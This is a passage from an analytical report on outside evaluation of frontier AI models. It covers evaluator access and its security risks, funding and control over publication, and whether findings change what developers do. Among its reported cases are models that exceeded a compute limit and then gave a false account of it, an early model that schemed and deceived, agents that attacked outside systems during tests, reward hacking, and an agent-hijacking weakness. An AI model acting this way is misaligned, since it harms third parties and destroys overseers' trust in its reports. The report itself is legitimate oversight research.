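White-box methods also have limits. A pattern in the activations may only correlate with the idea of a test, and suppressing it could disturb other behaviour. An evaluator would need to check that suppressing an unrelated pattern of similar strength did not produce the same misbehaviour.

### What evaluators received

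Companies report giving much less access than Apollo wants. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers using public documents and a survey. Its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so it doesn't cover the embedded evaluators who started work at Anthropic and OpenAI later that year.

| Model | Outside testing before release | Deepest access reported | Longest test period |
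|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | British and American institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | Helpful-only version, with reasoning for those who needed it | Two to three weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Filters off | Two to three weeks |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI, SecureBio and others | Helpful-only version | Not given |
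| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | British institute | Early version, with full reasoning | Not given |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Not specified | Not given | Not given |
| GLM 5 (Z.ai) | None | None | None |
| Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral | No public mention | Not given | Not given |

The survey asked companies to choose from five options the deepest access they had given any evaluator. The two deepest were fine-tuning without safety checks and direct access to activations or weights. OpenAI and Meta chose the third, a helpful-only version of the model, and Google chose the fourth. On the scale that Charnock and colleagues propose, all three gave Level 1 access to the model. OpenAI and Google did not meet the Level 1 requirement for time, because they gave evaluators three weeks, which is only 15 working days. All three also capped the number of requests, but set higher limits for evaluators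 than for customers.

OpenAI shared more information about its safeguards. It gave the British institute prototypes, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the reasoning of the monitoring models. OpenAI says this made weaknesses easier to find. Describing an evaluator's access as a single level can hide such differences, since an evaluator may know a lot about the filters and nothing about the model's internals.

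The timing of tests also matters, because a model can cause harm during internal use. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after many of its teams had begun using the model. Meta said its outside tests came before broad internal use.

Access has not grown steadily. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4 in its previous comparison, published in 2025, so Meta has improved a great deal. But Google's longest test period for Gemini 2.5 Pro was three to five weeks, longer than for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Z.ai had a Chinese government-affiliated academy test an earlier model, with no limit on requests, but commissioned no outside tests of GLM 5.

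xAI said in the same survey that an evaluator had more than five weeks with a helpful-only version of Grok 4. If so, it exceeded the 20 working days that Charnock and colleagues believed no frontier company had gone beyond. xAI did not name the evaluator, however, so nobody else can confirm the claim or judge what the evaluator did with the time.

These are mostly companies' own accounts, and each figure describes the best access any one evaluator received, so others may have had less. Evaluators also sometimes turn down a test themselves. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate the model directly, because it was short of staff and already had a longer project under way with OpenAI.

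### Why developers hold back

Developers have specific reasons to fear deeper access. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used seemingly harmless word probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. Activations and gradients could reveal more. A helpful-only model would also be valuable to a criminal who stole an evaluator's password, because it would help with a cyberattack that the public version would refuse to discuss.

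Evaluators often work for several competing companies. Even an honest evaluator may carry know-how from one company to another, because a confidentiality agreement cannot make people forget what they have learned. Longer tests can also delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much during testing that the results no longer describe the product.

The closest real case to what developers fear began in February 2023, when Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. But evaluators can do most Level 2 work, and some Level 3 work, through an interface that leaves the weights on the developer's servers.

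### RUSI's framework

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) map the security risks, using the LLaMA leak as one example. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists. Google supported the project.

They rate how much each kind of access would help with each kind of attack or accident. Four rows show the pattern:

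| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| See training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |

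Even black-box access carries some risk, because a rival could collect a model's answers and train a copy on them. Access that allows changes to a model's internals is the most dangerous overall. A "high" rating from Hurel and colleagues means that an attack would be much harder without that access, not that one is likely. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of their examples come from other settings, such as stolen passwords for a sales chatbot. The ratings can help a company choose its protections, but they are weak evidence for refusing access altogether.

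The framework seems to conflict with the view of Charnock and colleagues that companies could grant Level 2 access now without significant security risks, because Level 2 includes fine-tuning, which Hurel and colleagues count as changing the internals. The risk depends largely on how the fine-tuning is arranged. If the evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy that stays on the developer's servers and is deleted afterwards, the public version is not at risk of tampering. The altered copy could still be misused while it exists, so the developer would have to guard it closely.

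Hurel and colleagues recommend isolated environments for fine-tuning, hardware security keys, screening of evaluators' staff and a duty to report breaches. They assign all the technical controls to developers and treat the contractual ones as a shared responsibility. They also want companies, evaluators and governments to agree on common terms for access, and to revise the risk ratings as real evaluations produce evidence.

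Two of their proposals could make evaluators' work harder. One is a security assessment before access begins, which a government institute could pass more easily than a non-profit with 15 staff. If companies shared standards, an evaluator could prepare for one assessment instead of a different one at each company.

Developers could also log evaluators' sessions and review patterns in their queries. This could reveal an attempt to copy the model, but evaluators don't want developers to keep their prompts. As a compromise, developers could record who connected, when, and how many requests they sent, without storing the text. They could still notice an unusual volume of requests, but would miss someone who copied the model slowly.

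### Studying a model's internals without taking them away

Secure enclaves, which keep data hidden from a machine's operator, could ease this conflict. Evaluators could run their code on the activations inside the enclave and receive only the results that both sides had agreed to release.

This would suit a test with a fixed question, such as whether a known pattern linked to recognising a test appears more often in dangerous scenarios. It would suit exploratory work less well, because a researcher who finds something odd will want to look at it from several angles, and each new kind of output might need fresh approval. The outputs also need limits, because someone could reconstruct part of the model from enough detailed results.

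Charnock and colleagues say that such tools must become more efficient and less burdensome before evaluators can use them reliably at scale. Based on Tinfoil's figures, examining internals in an enclave appears to slow the work by about a third, which is tolerable for a short study but awkward in a two-week test period. For exploratory work, it may be more practical for the evaluator to work on the developer's premises, although this lets the developer see what the evaluator is looking for.

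### When the model gets out of the test

These protections mostly guard against people. Hurel and colleagues distinguish deliberate attacks and human mistakes from misbehaviour by the model itself, and concentrate on the first two. The accidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, showed why model misbehaviour needs the same attention. Models also reached real systems during tests run by outside organisations or partners, in cases involving Meta, Google and Anthropic. Anthropic temporarily halted external cyber evaluations.

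Cyber tests are especially prone to such accidents. To measure what a model can do, evaluators give it hacking tools, encourage it to persist and often switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. The test environment then has to prevent the harm that those safeguards normally would. If a supposedly closed network has a route to the internet, the model may attack a real company's computers as if they were part of the exercise.

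Outside testing can also make it unclear who is responsible for securing the test environment. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator may write the task, and a contractor or cloud provider may run the machines. Each could assume that another has checked the network. A contract could prevent this by naming one party to confirm that the environment is sealed before the first run, and another with the power to stop the test. Both would need a live record of the model's connections, since reviewing the logs a week later would be too late to prevent damage.

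Hurel and colleagues propose agreements on reporting incidents and handling unexpected discoveries, with the developer and evaluator sharing responsibility. For cyber tests, those agreements should also cover the owners of any outside systems the model reaches, since they did not consent to the test and may be the last to learn of it.

Stopping tests after an accident protects these third parties while the developer finds the fault. A long halt is also risky, because the company's staff may keep using the model while outsiders can't examine it. It is safer to restart the tests that need no network connection first, and to delay those that give the model live tools until someone outside the team that built the test environment has checked it.

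## Who pays for an evaluation and who decides what is published

Deep access does little for the public if the developer can shape what the evaluator reports. It can do this by paying the evaluator, supplying free access or computing, reviewing the report before release, or choosing which results appear. All four have legitimate uses, and an evaluator may avoid one kind of influence but still be subject to another. METR, for instance, takes no money from AI companies but lets them remove confidential material from its reports.

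### Paying for the work

It is reasonable to ask developers to pay the specialists who write and run the tests, since developers profit from the models and create the risks. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should grow into an industry like other established ones, in which evaluators earn fair pay. Apollo therefore generally asks its clients to pay "a fair market value".

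An evaluator may avoid upsetting a client it depends on. Apollo refuses work if the payment is "contingent upon the outcome", which rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator can still hope for another contract. Payment can also bias an evaluation in which every finding is true. If a developer pays for a test of hacking but not for one of deception, the public gets an accurate report that leaves out deception.

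Apollo also limits its dependence on the organisations it evaluates by accepting no grants or investments from them, only payment for evaluation contracts. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) described its move from a non-profit to a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose. Some of its board seats will go to "mission directors" who are independent of its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations.

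METR relies on donations instead. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months, so philanthropy can fund at least one leading evaluator on a large scale. Donations may not be enough to fund the many auditors that new laws could require. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model.

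Donations can also create conflicts of interest. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. She listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. Many of these employees own shares in their company, so a damaging report could cost them money.

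Anthropic is trying two ways of funding embedded evaluators. It will pay Accenture directly, while the non-profits it is talking to would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard because of the joint group, and a harsh report could put at risk a commercial relationship much larger than the evaluation fee.

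### Free access and computing

Evaluators can get funding from someone other than the developer, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model. Free use of released models is also useful, because a search for rare failures can take millions of prompts. A small non-profit that had to pay for them might have to settle for a sample too small to find those failures.

METR says it "has not accepted funding from AI companies" but uses "significant free tokens". It uses these for general research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company that withdrew its tokens would therefore also raise the cost of METR's other work, including studies unrelated to that company. METR could reduce this dependence by buying the tokens it needs for ordinary research and accepting free ones only for evaluations.

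An evaluator needs the developer's permission to see its next unreleased model. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence PBC, said in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that privileged access "comes at a cost". A developer can therefore benefit from this dependence without making a threat.

### Reviewing a report before release

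Developers have good reasons to read a report before the public does, such as correcting errors and protecting trade secrets. They can also fairly ask an evaluator to omit details that would help an attacker exploit a weakness, as long as the public still learns how serious the weakness was.

A company's review is harder to judge when it changes a report's emphasis. OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood Research's report on how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

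METR and Redwood also said that, when drafting, editing and redacting the report, they were influenced by the worry that other developers might not invite outsiders in after a serious incident if the report was too damaging. An evaluator can therefore feel pressure from companies that might invite it in later, as well as from the one it is reviewing.

As a safeguard, an evaluator can say what kinds of material it removed and whether the removals affected its conclusions. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed three kinds of removed material: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. He said that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions. For its review of four companies in early 2026, METR published a similar statement covering all four,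 with any exceptions marked in the report.

Readers still have to trust METR about the missing passages, because they cannot see them. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to both the company and an oversight body. The public would get a shorter statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. If the company disputed a finding, a separate panel of evaluators would examine it, and any unresolved disagreement would stay on the record. The company could then keep its secrets from the public, but it would not be the only reader of the full findings outside the evaluator.

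### The dispute over embedded evaluators

The right to publish became contentious in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating with evaluators who would work inside their offices. In September, Amodei said such evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as of 5 October.

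The companies' main fear was that evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch embedded teams and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, but the information a company most wants to protect can be what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. For example, if a training method taught a model to deceive, an evaluator could hardly explain the problem without describing some of the method.

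Anthropic told Reuters the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications if they have worked with it before. For new firms, however, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had already progressed by 8 October.

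OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters saw a contract in which one of the AI companies bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without its consent. Such clauses are common among technology companies. Their effect depends on who decides what counts as confidential, since a company that decides this alone could apply the label to almost anything an embedded evaluator sees.

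By then, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed the evaluators' public letter of minimum conditions. In it, the evaluators ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The question of retaliation arose in October, when two of the three safety researchers OpenAI had fired said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported. OpenAI disputed this.

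OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, announced in November, falls between the two positions. According to Apollo's summary of the terms, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something an employee told Apollo.

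These terms would make it awkward for OpenAI to withhold a serious finding, since readers would learn that something was missing. Transluce's terms are more restrictive, because it cannot publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Nobody outside the company can test those models independently, so the public cannot get these results elsewhere.

Anthropic's exception for new firms is also a concern. A new evaluator has no established reputation and probably needs the work more, so it is poorly placed to resist changes to its report. A time limit on the exception would help. For instance, Anthropic could review a new firm's first report closely and then give the firm the same rights as the others.

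### What four evaluators promise

METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI and Gray Swan have all published statements on these issues, but their promises cover different things.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) is the most detailed public account of confidentiality. It describes six levels of secrecy, which cover funding and relationships with companies as well as models. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows what it is. They also avoid denying that they have access to a model, because a series of denials would reveal which one they do have.

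These rules protect developers, but they also limit what some of the best-informed people can say publicly. METR's staff may comment on AI companies using "public information only". They may say that a company's safety policy lacks a certain component, but outside official communications they are asked not to say that no company has anything close to a certain ability. Someone who has just tested several unreleased models may therefore have to leave an inaccurate public claim uncorrected. METR's policy also treats relationships and evaluation timelines as sensitive, so the public might never hear that a company had cancelled a test.

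Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists donors who gave at least $70,000 and most of its paid projects worth at least $30,000. Epoch, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Before accepting a partner, it considers whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs", but it presents this as one of several considerations rather than a requirement. Epoch also commits to disclosing "any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry".

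Epoch invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio, because it expects them to gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most. This policy is hard to reconcile with the idea that evaluators should have no financial interest in the companies they measure, although a single benchmark score is unlikely to change the portfolio's value much.

Gray Swan promises "full editorial control over its findings" only for its public evaluations, so readers can't tell from this promise who controls the results of its private work for AI companies.

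| Evaluator | Money from developers | Confidentiality | Control of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None, but accepts free tokens | Six levels, codenames and limits on staff comments | Companies can redact secrets; METR states whether this affected its conclusions |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees that do not depend on the result | New projects start at the strictest level | Refuses work that would misrepresent its research |
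| Epoch AI | Paid projects, listed publicly | Prefers public work, with exceptions such as some government advice | Seeks full editorial independence before accepting a partner |
| Gray Swan | Private evaluations for AI companies; pays for its public ones itself | Publishes results of public tests for anyone to reuse with credit | Full control, for public evaluations |

METR's policy protects best against financial pressure, and Gray Swan most clearly claims control of the text. But all four organisations wrote these statements about themselves. Readers can check some of the promises, such as Epoch's list of clients, but would need the contracts to check most of the others.

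### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch's promise to disclose data access agreements covers what went wrong with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. FrontierMath is the best-known case of a developer funding a benchmark and then using it to promote its own model, although the benchmark does not test safety.

Epoch released the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for its development. It disclosed OpenAI's support in December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored roughly 25%, far above any earlier model. In January 2025, after public criticism, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and it should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI had agreed verbally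 not to train on the material, and Epoch kept a separate set of problems that OpenAI could not see.

Expert mathematicians are expensive, and FrontierMath might not have existed without OpenAI's funding. OpenAI's access to the problems does not prove that it misused them, but people reading about o3's score in December could not take that access into account. A rival that had never seen the problems would also have been at a disadvantage, even if OpenAI had used them only to decide which of its own models to develop further.

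Comparing a model's scores on problems its developer has seen and problems it hasn't could reveal an advantage from that access, but the check is weak if the unseen set is small. With 50 unseen problems, for example, a score of 25% has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about six percentage points, so a five-point gain from the developer's access could easily go undetected.

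Epoch now lists its work for OpenAI by year and project. The list includes the development of FrontierMath in 2024 and 2025, and two projects in 2026: an audit of the benchmark's data, and software to verify answers to a set of open problems. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving also gave $70,000 for improvements to the benchmark in March 2025, and Schmidt Sciences supported a pilot of the open problems that December. Google DeepMind hired Epoch in 2026 to evaluate its mathematics system on FrontierMath.

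OpenAI therefore remains involved, but readers can now see this. Even with disclosure, an audit that began with the problems one company's model got wrong would tend to find the errors that had lowered that company's score. An auditor could avoid this by checking a random sample of problems, or by starting with failures from several companies' models.

### Publishing the best of several results

A developer can also mislead readers by leaving out accurate results. If it tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score will probably be too high, because each score differs a little from the true value by chance.

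The chance that one score falls less than x standard errors above the true value is written Φ(x), from the normal distribution. The chance that all ten do is:

Φ(x)¹⁰

This equals one half when Φ(x) is about 0.933, or x ≈ 1.5. The best score therefore has an even chance of being at least 1.5 standard errors too good. On average it is 1.54 standard errors too good.

To see the effect on a safety score, take a model that gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts. On a test of 12,000 prompts, the standard error is about 0.13 percentage points:

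| Equally good versions tested | Average advantage of the best, in standard errors | Expected published rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.93% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.80% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.74% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.71% |

The effect is small on such a large test. With only 1,000 prompts, the best of ten versions would have an expected rate of about 1.3%, making the model look a third safer than it is. Small tests are therefore easier to exploit, as are rankings in which many models have almost the same score.

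Companies have good reasons to test several versions privately. They may want to find the best one, and an early score for a model they never release could mislead buyers. If the versions differ in quality, some of the top-scoring version's lead will be real, but a reader who sees only one score cannot tell how much. Publishing the number of versions tested would let readers discount the score. Retesting the top-scoring version on new questions would be better, because luck in the first test does not carry over. MLCommons bans unofficial results, which guards against this kind of selection.

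### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence that developers test this way comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chatbot Arena. On this website, people type a question, compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. The ratings measure people's preferences, not safety, but a developer could select results from a safety test in the same way.

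Singh and colleagues analysed two million comparisons of 243 models from 42 developers. They found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had ten private models on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. They found no private models from academic laboratories.

To measure the role of chance, they submitted two identical copies of a small model from the company Cohere. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

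LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. LMArena is right that the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. If the margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, so two identical models will often differ by that much. But this noise also lets a developer raise its score by testing several copies of a model and publishing only the best result. At the same standard error, a developer would gain about six points on average by publishing the better of two identical models, and about 22 by publishing the best of 27.

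The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also simulated it, but they report the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that they chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. This criticism is fair because the spread determines the gain. LMArena estimates that 50 private tests would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that new votes would then gradually erase the advantage.

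This defence is sound in the long run but weaker at launch, when a high ranking attracts the most attention. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Suppose a model starts with an 11-point advantage from 3,000 votes, and those votes still count towards its rating. After another 2,000 votes, it would still have about three-fifths of the advantage, or nearly seven points. LMArena could remove what remained by dropping the earlier votes.

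Singh and colleagues also described the private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena answered that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed. It also promised that a future policy would say explicitly that everyone may test several versions. That suggests the existing rules had not made this clear, so smaller developers may not have known to ask.

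In its first reply, LMArena said that it published only the score of the model a company released, which prevented the company from reporting its highest test score. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought this missed the point, because a company can wait for the scores and then release whichever model did best.

Private testing also gives companies data. When a model takes part through its developer's own service, the developer receives every question people ask it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to votes by people.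 The experiment is still good evidence that such data can help a company train for this style of test.

One of the factual disputes is mostly about definitions. LMArena said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard and that the paper had put them at 8.8%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's estimate for models with downloadable weights brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%.

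Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said their own experience submitting models had prompted the study. They wanted LMArena to publish every result permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each developer to a small number of versions at once, such as three. LMArena's list of planned changes included neither.

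### The government study that never appeared

Public bodies can hold back findings too. In October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence ran a two-day exercise in which about 40 AI researchers attacked AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, but the finished report never came out.

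The systems tested included Meta's Llama model, a video avatar generator from Synthesia and a security product from Robust Intelligence. Company representatives attended. Researchers got Llama to explain how to join terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati, and got other systems to reveal personal data or help with cyberattacks. They also reported that some risk categories in NIST's own framework were too vague to use. Developers and other evaluators could have learned from both kinds of finding.

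According to The Decoder's summary of reporting by *WIRED*, people familiar with the matter said officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said such studies were already very difficult to publish under President Biden. One participant suspected that opposition to work on diversity played a part. The motive is not certain, because these sources were anonymous and both NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

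Moving control over publication from a company to a government agency removes the commercial reason to withhold findings but introduces a political one, because the agency's leaders answer to politicians who may not want a particular finding made public. The agency could guard against this pressure by announcing a publication date before testing starts and giving its outside partner the right to publish if the agency misses that date. Officials could still remove details that would help an attacker, but they would find it harder to shelve a whole report without explanation.

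## Whether outside evaluations change what developers do

A published finding improves safety only if someone acts on it. Developers may fix faults without telling the public, and may release models despite having described their faults in detail. An evaluator that accepts a developer's terms gives up some independence, mainly in the hope that the developer will act on its findings.

An outside evaluation could lead a developer to repair a safeguard, or to delay, restrict or cancel a release. It could also help the public learn more about a model, or lead a buyer to choose a different one. Patricia Paskov of the auditing institute AVERI described the intended process to NPR as a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests before the developer decides whether to release the model.

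### The Belfer Center's count of responses

In November 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in which Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence that outside evaluations change what developers do. They gathered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations issued between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

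The researchers classed 211 of the findings as adverse, meaning that they came from empirical work, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a possible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. They then looked at 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk.

Casper and colleagues found no qualifying company response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). A response qualified only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly credited the finding. The mitigation also had to be proportionate to the risk. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

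The count leaves out silent repairs and repairs that a company announced without saying who had found the fault, so it does not show that developers ignored 86% of the serious problems. If developers fixed half of the 179 problems, or about 90, they would have credited outsiders for 25 of those fixes, a little over a quarter. That share is believable for companies that seldom explain changes to their safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses.

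The 25 documented responses could also overstate the effect of outside work, since a company may credit an evaluator for a fix it had already planned. Some developers with no documented response may have had good reason to leave their models unchanged. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are getting less accurate as systems become more complex. A developer with good grounds to doubt a result could still say so publicly.

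The 86% also combines evaluations that developers invited with evaluations they had no part in, so it doesn't show whether developers respond more often to evaluators they work with than to others. An evaluator deciding whether to sign a confidentiality agreement would want to know this.

### Three releases in 2025

Individual releases show how hard it can be to trace a decision back to a finding.

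OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and its system card included results from Apollo Research. In one test, Apollo gave o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, a limit of 100 computing credits and told them not to change it. The models raised the limit to 500 and gave a false account of what they had done. In the card, OpenAI warned users about such gaps between the models' words and actions but did not announce a fix, and it went ahead with the release. OpenAI and Apollo later tested a training method meant to reduce this kind of behaviour, so the finding may have had a delayed effect.

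Apollo's findings on Claude Opus 4 were more serious. After testing an early version, Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic published this advice in its system card when it released a later version in May 2025. Anthropic said the early version had been too willing to follow harmful instructions and that it had since largely fixed the problem. The version Apollo tested was never released to the public, but Anthropic's account does not establish whether Apollo's warning prompted the fix. Developers routinely keep training early versions, so Anthropic's staff might have made the fix anyway.

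Outside influence is easiest to trace in OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to become dangerously skilled in biology or hacking. Its staff ran the retraining experiments because few outsiders had the equipment. Over several weeks before the release, outside reviewers examined the methods and results and recommended changes. OpenAI altered its final procedure and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

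The reviewers improved the evidence behind the release, which is valuable because OpenAI cannot recall the model's weights once they are public. But they did not fix a safeguard, and OpenAI does not say that their advice changed its decision to release. OpenAI does say in its post that outside assessments in general have shaped deployment decisions. It gives examples of better tests and additional expert judgement, but none of a release that it delayed or cancelled.

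### What a comparative benchmark can change

A benchmark of released models can produce some of the four effects but not others:

| Effect | Benchmark of released models | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired safeguard | Possible, but only after the public has the model | Possible before anyone outside the company uses the model |
| Changed release decision | Only for a later model, or if the developer withdraws the current one | Possible |
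| Better public information | Strong on differences between companies | Can cover unreleased models, if the developer permits publication |
| Purchaser's choice | Its main strength | Weak, because testers usually examine one company's model at a time |

Outside evaluations can lead to repairs even without early access. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI, a US government centre, had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. By combining them with other techniques, an attacker could take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day. Faults in the software around a model can be fixed this quickly, but faults that come from training can take much longer, so finding those before release matters more.

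AILuminate can also lead to fixes before a model is released, because developers may run its practice prompts on an unfinished version. Practice results stay private, so the public could not tell how much the model had improved.

Changing a release decision is harder because the result has to be available before launch and the company has to treat it as a reason to wait. Few companies have said in advance which results would make them wait. The vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in safety frameworks lets a developer release a model after a bad evaluation and still plausibly claim to have followed its framework.

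Benchmarks are more useful to buyers, who need to compare products that are already on sale. Gray Swan's reward-hacking results, for example, are a good reason to prefer GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 3.8 Flash for unsupervised work. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, open-weight models from NVIDIA, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst. A hospital that must keep its data on its own machines may need an open-weight model, and could respond to these results only by supervising it more closely. There is little public evidence on how often buyers change models because of a safety score.

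Public comparisons may push companies to disclose more, but other pressures do the same. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The deadlines explain this at least as well as the institute's grades. The grades also did not stop companies from weakening their promises. The institute urged Anthropic to restore its earlier commitment to pause development, and Axios covered the same index in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

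### The case that private cooperation works

People who favour private cooperation can argue that the public record leaves out most of its benefits. If the AI Security Institute reports a fault to a developer before release and the developer fixes it, the developer has little reason to disclose the fault.

OpenAI's contracts make such repairs harder to see. According to the excerpts it published, the outputs of unreleased models are confidential, including those of early versions of models it later releases, and evaluators need written approval to publish anything about them. But OpenAI also said in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) that evaluators may publish without approval if they independently test the released model.

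Under these terms, a fault that OpenAI fixes before launch is harder to write about than one it leaves in place. Suppose an evaluator finds ten faults in an early version and OpenAI fixes eight. The evaluator can find the other two again in the public product and report them freely, but it needs permission to describe the eight fixes. A researcher who counted only published findings would see two faults with no response and miss the eight fixes. The Belfer Center's figure could be too pessimistic for this reason.

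However, the same secrecy can let a developer hide both a finding and its failure to act on it. This can happen when an evaluator cannot repeat the test on a public product, because the test needs a version without safeguards or the model never leaves the company.

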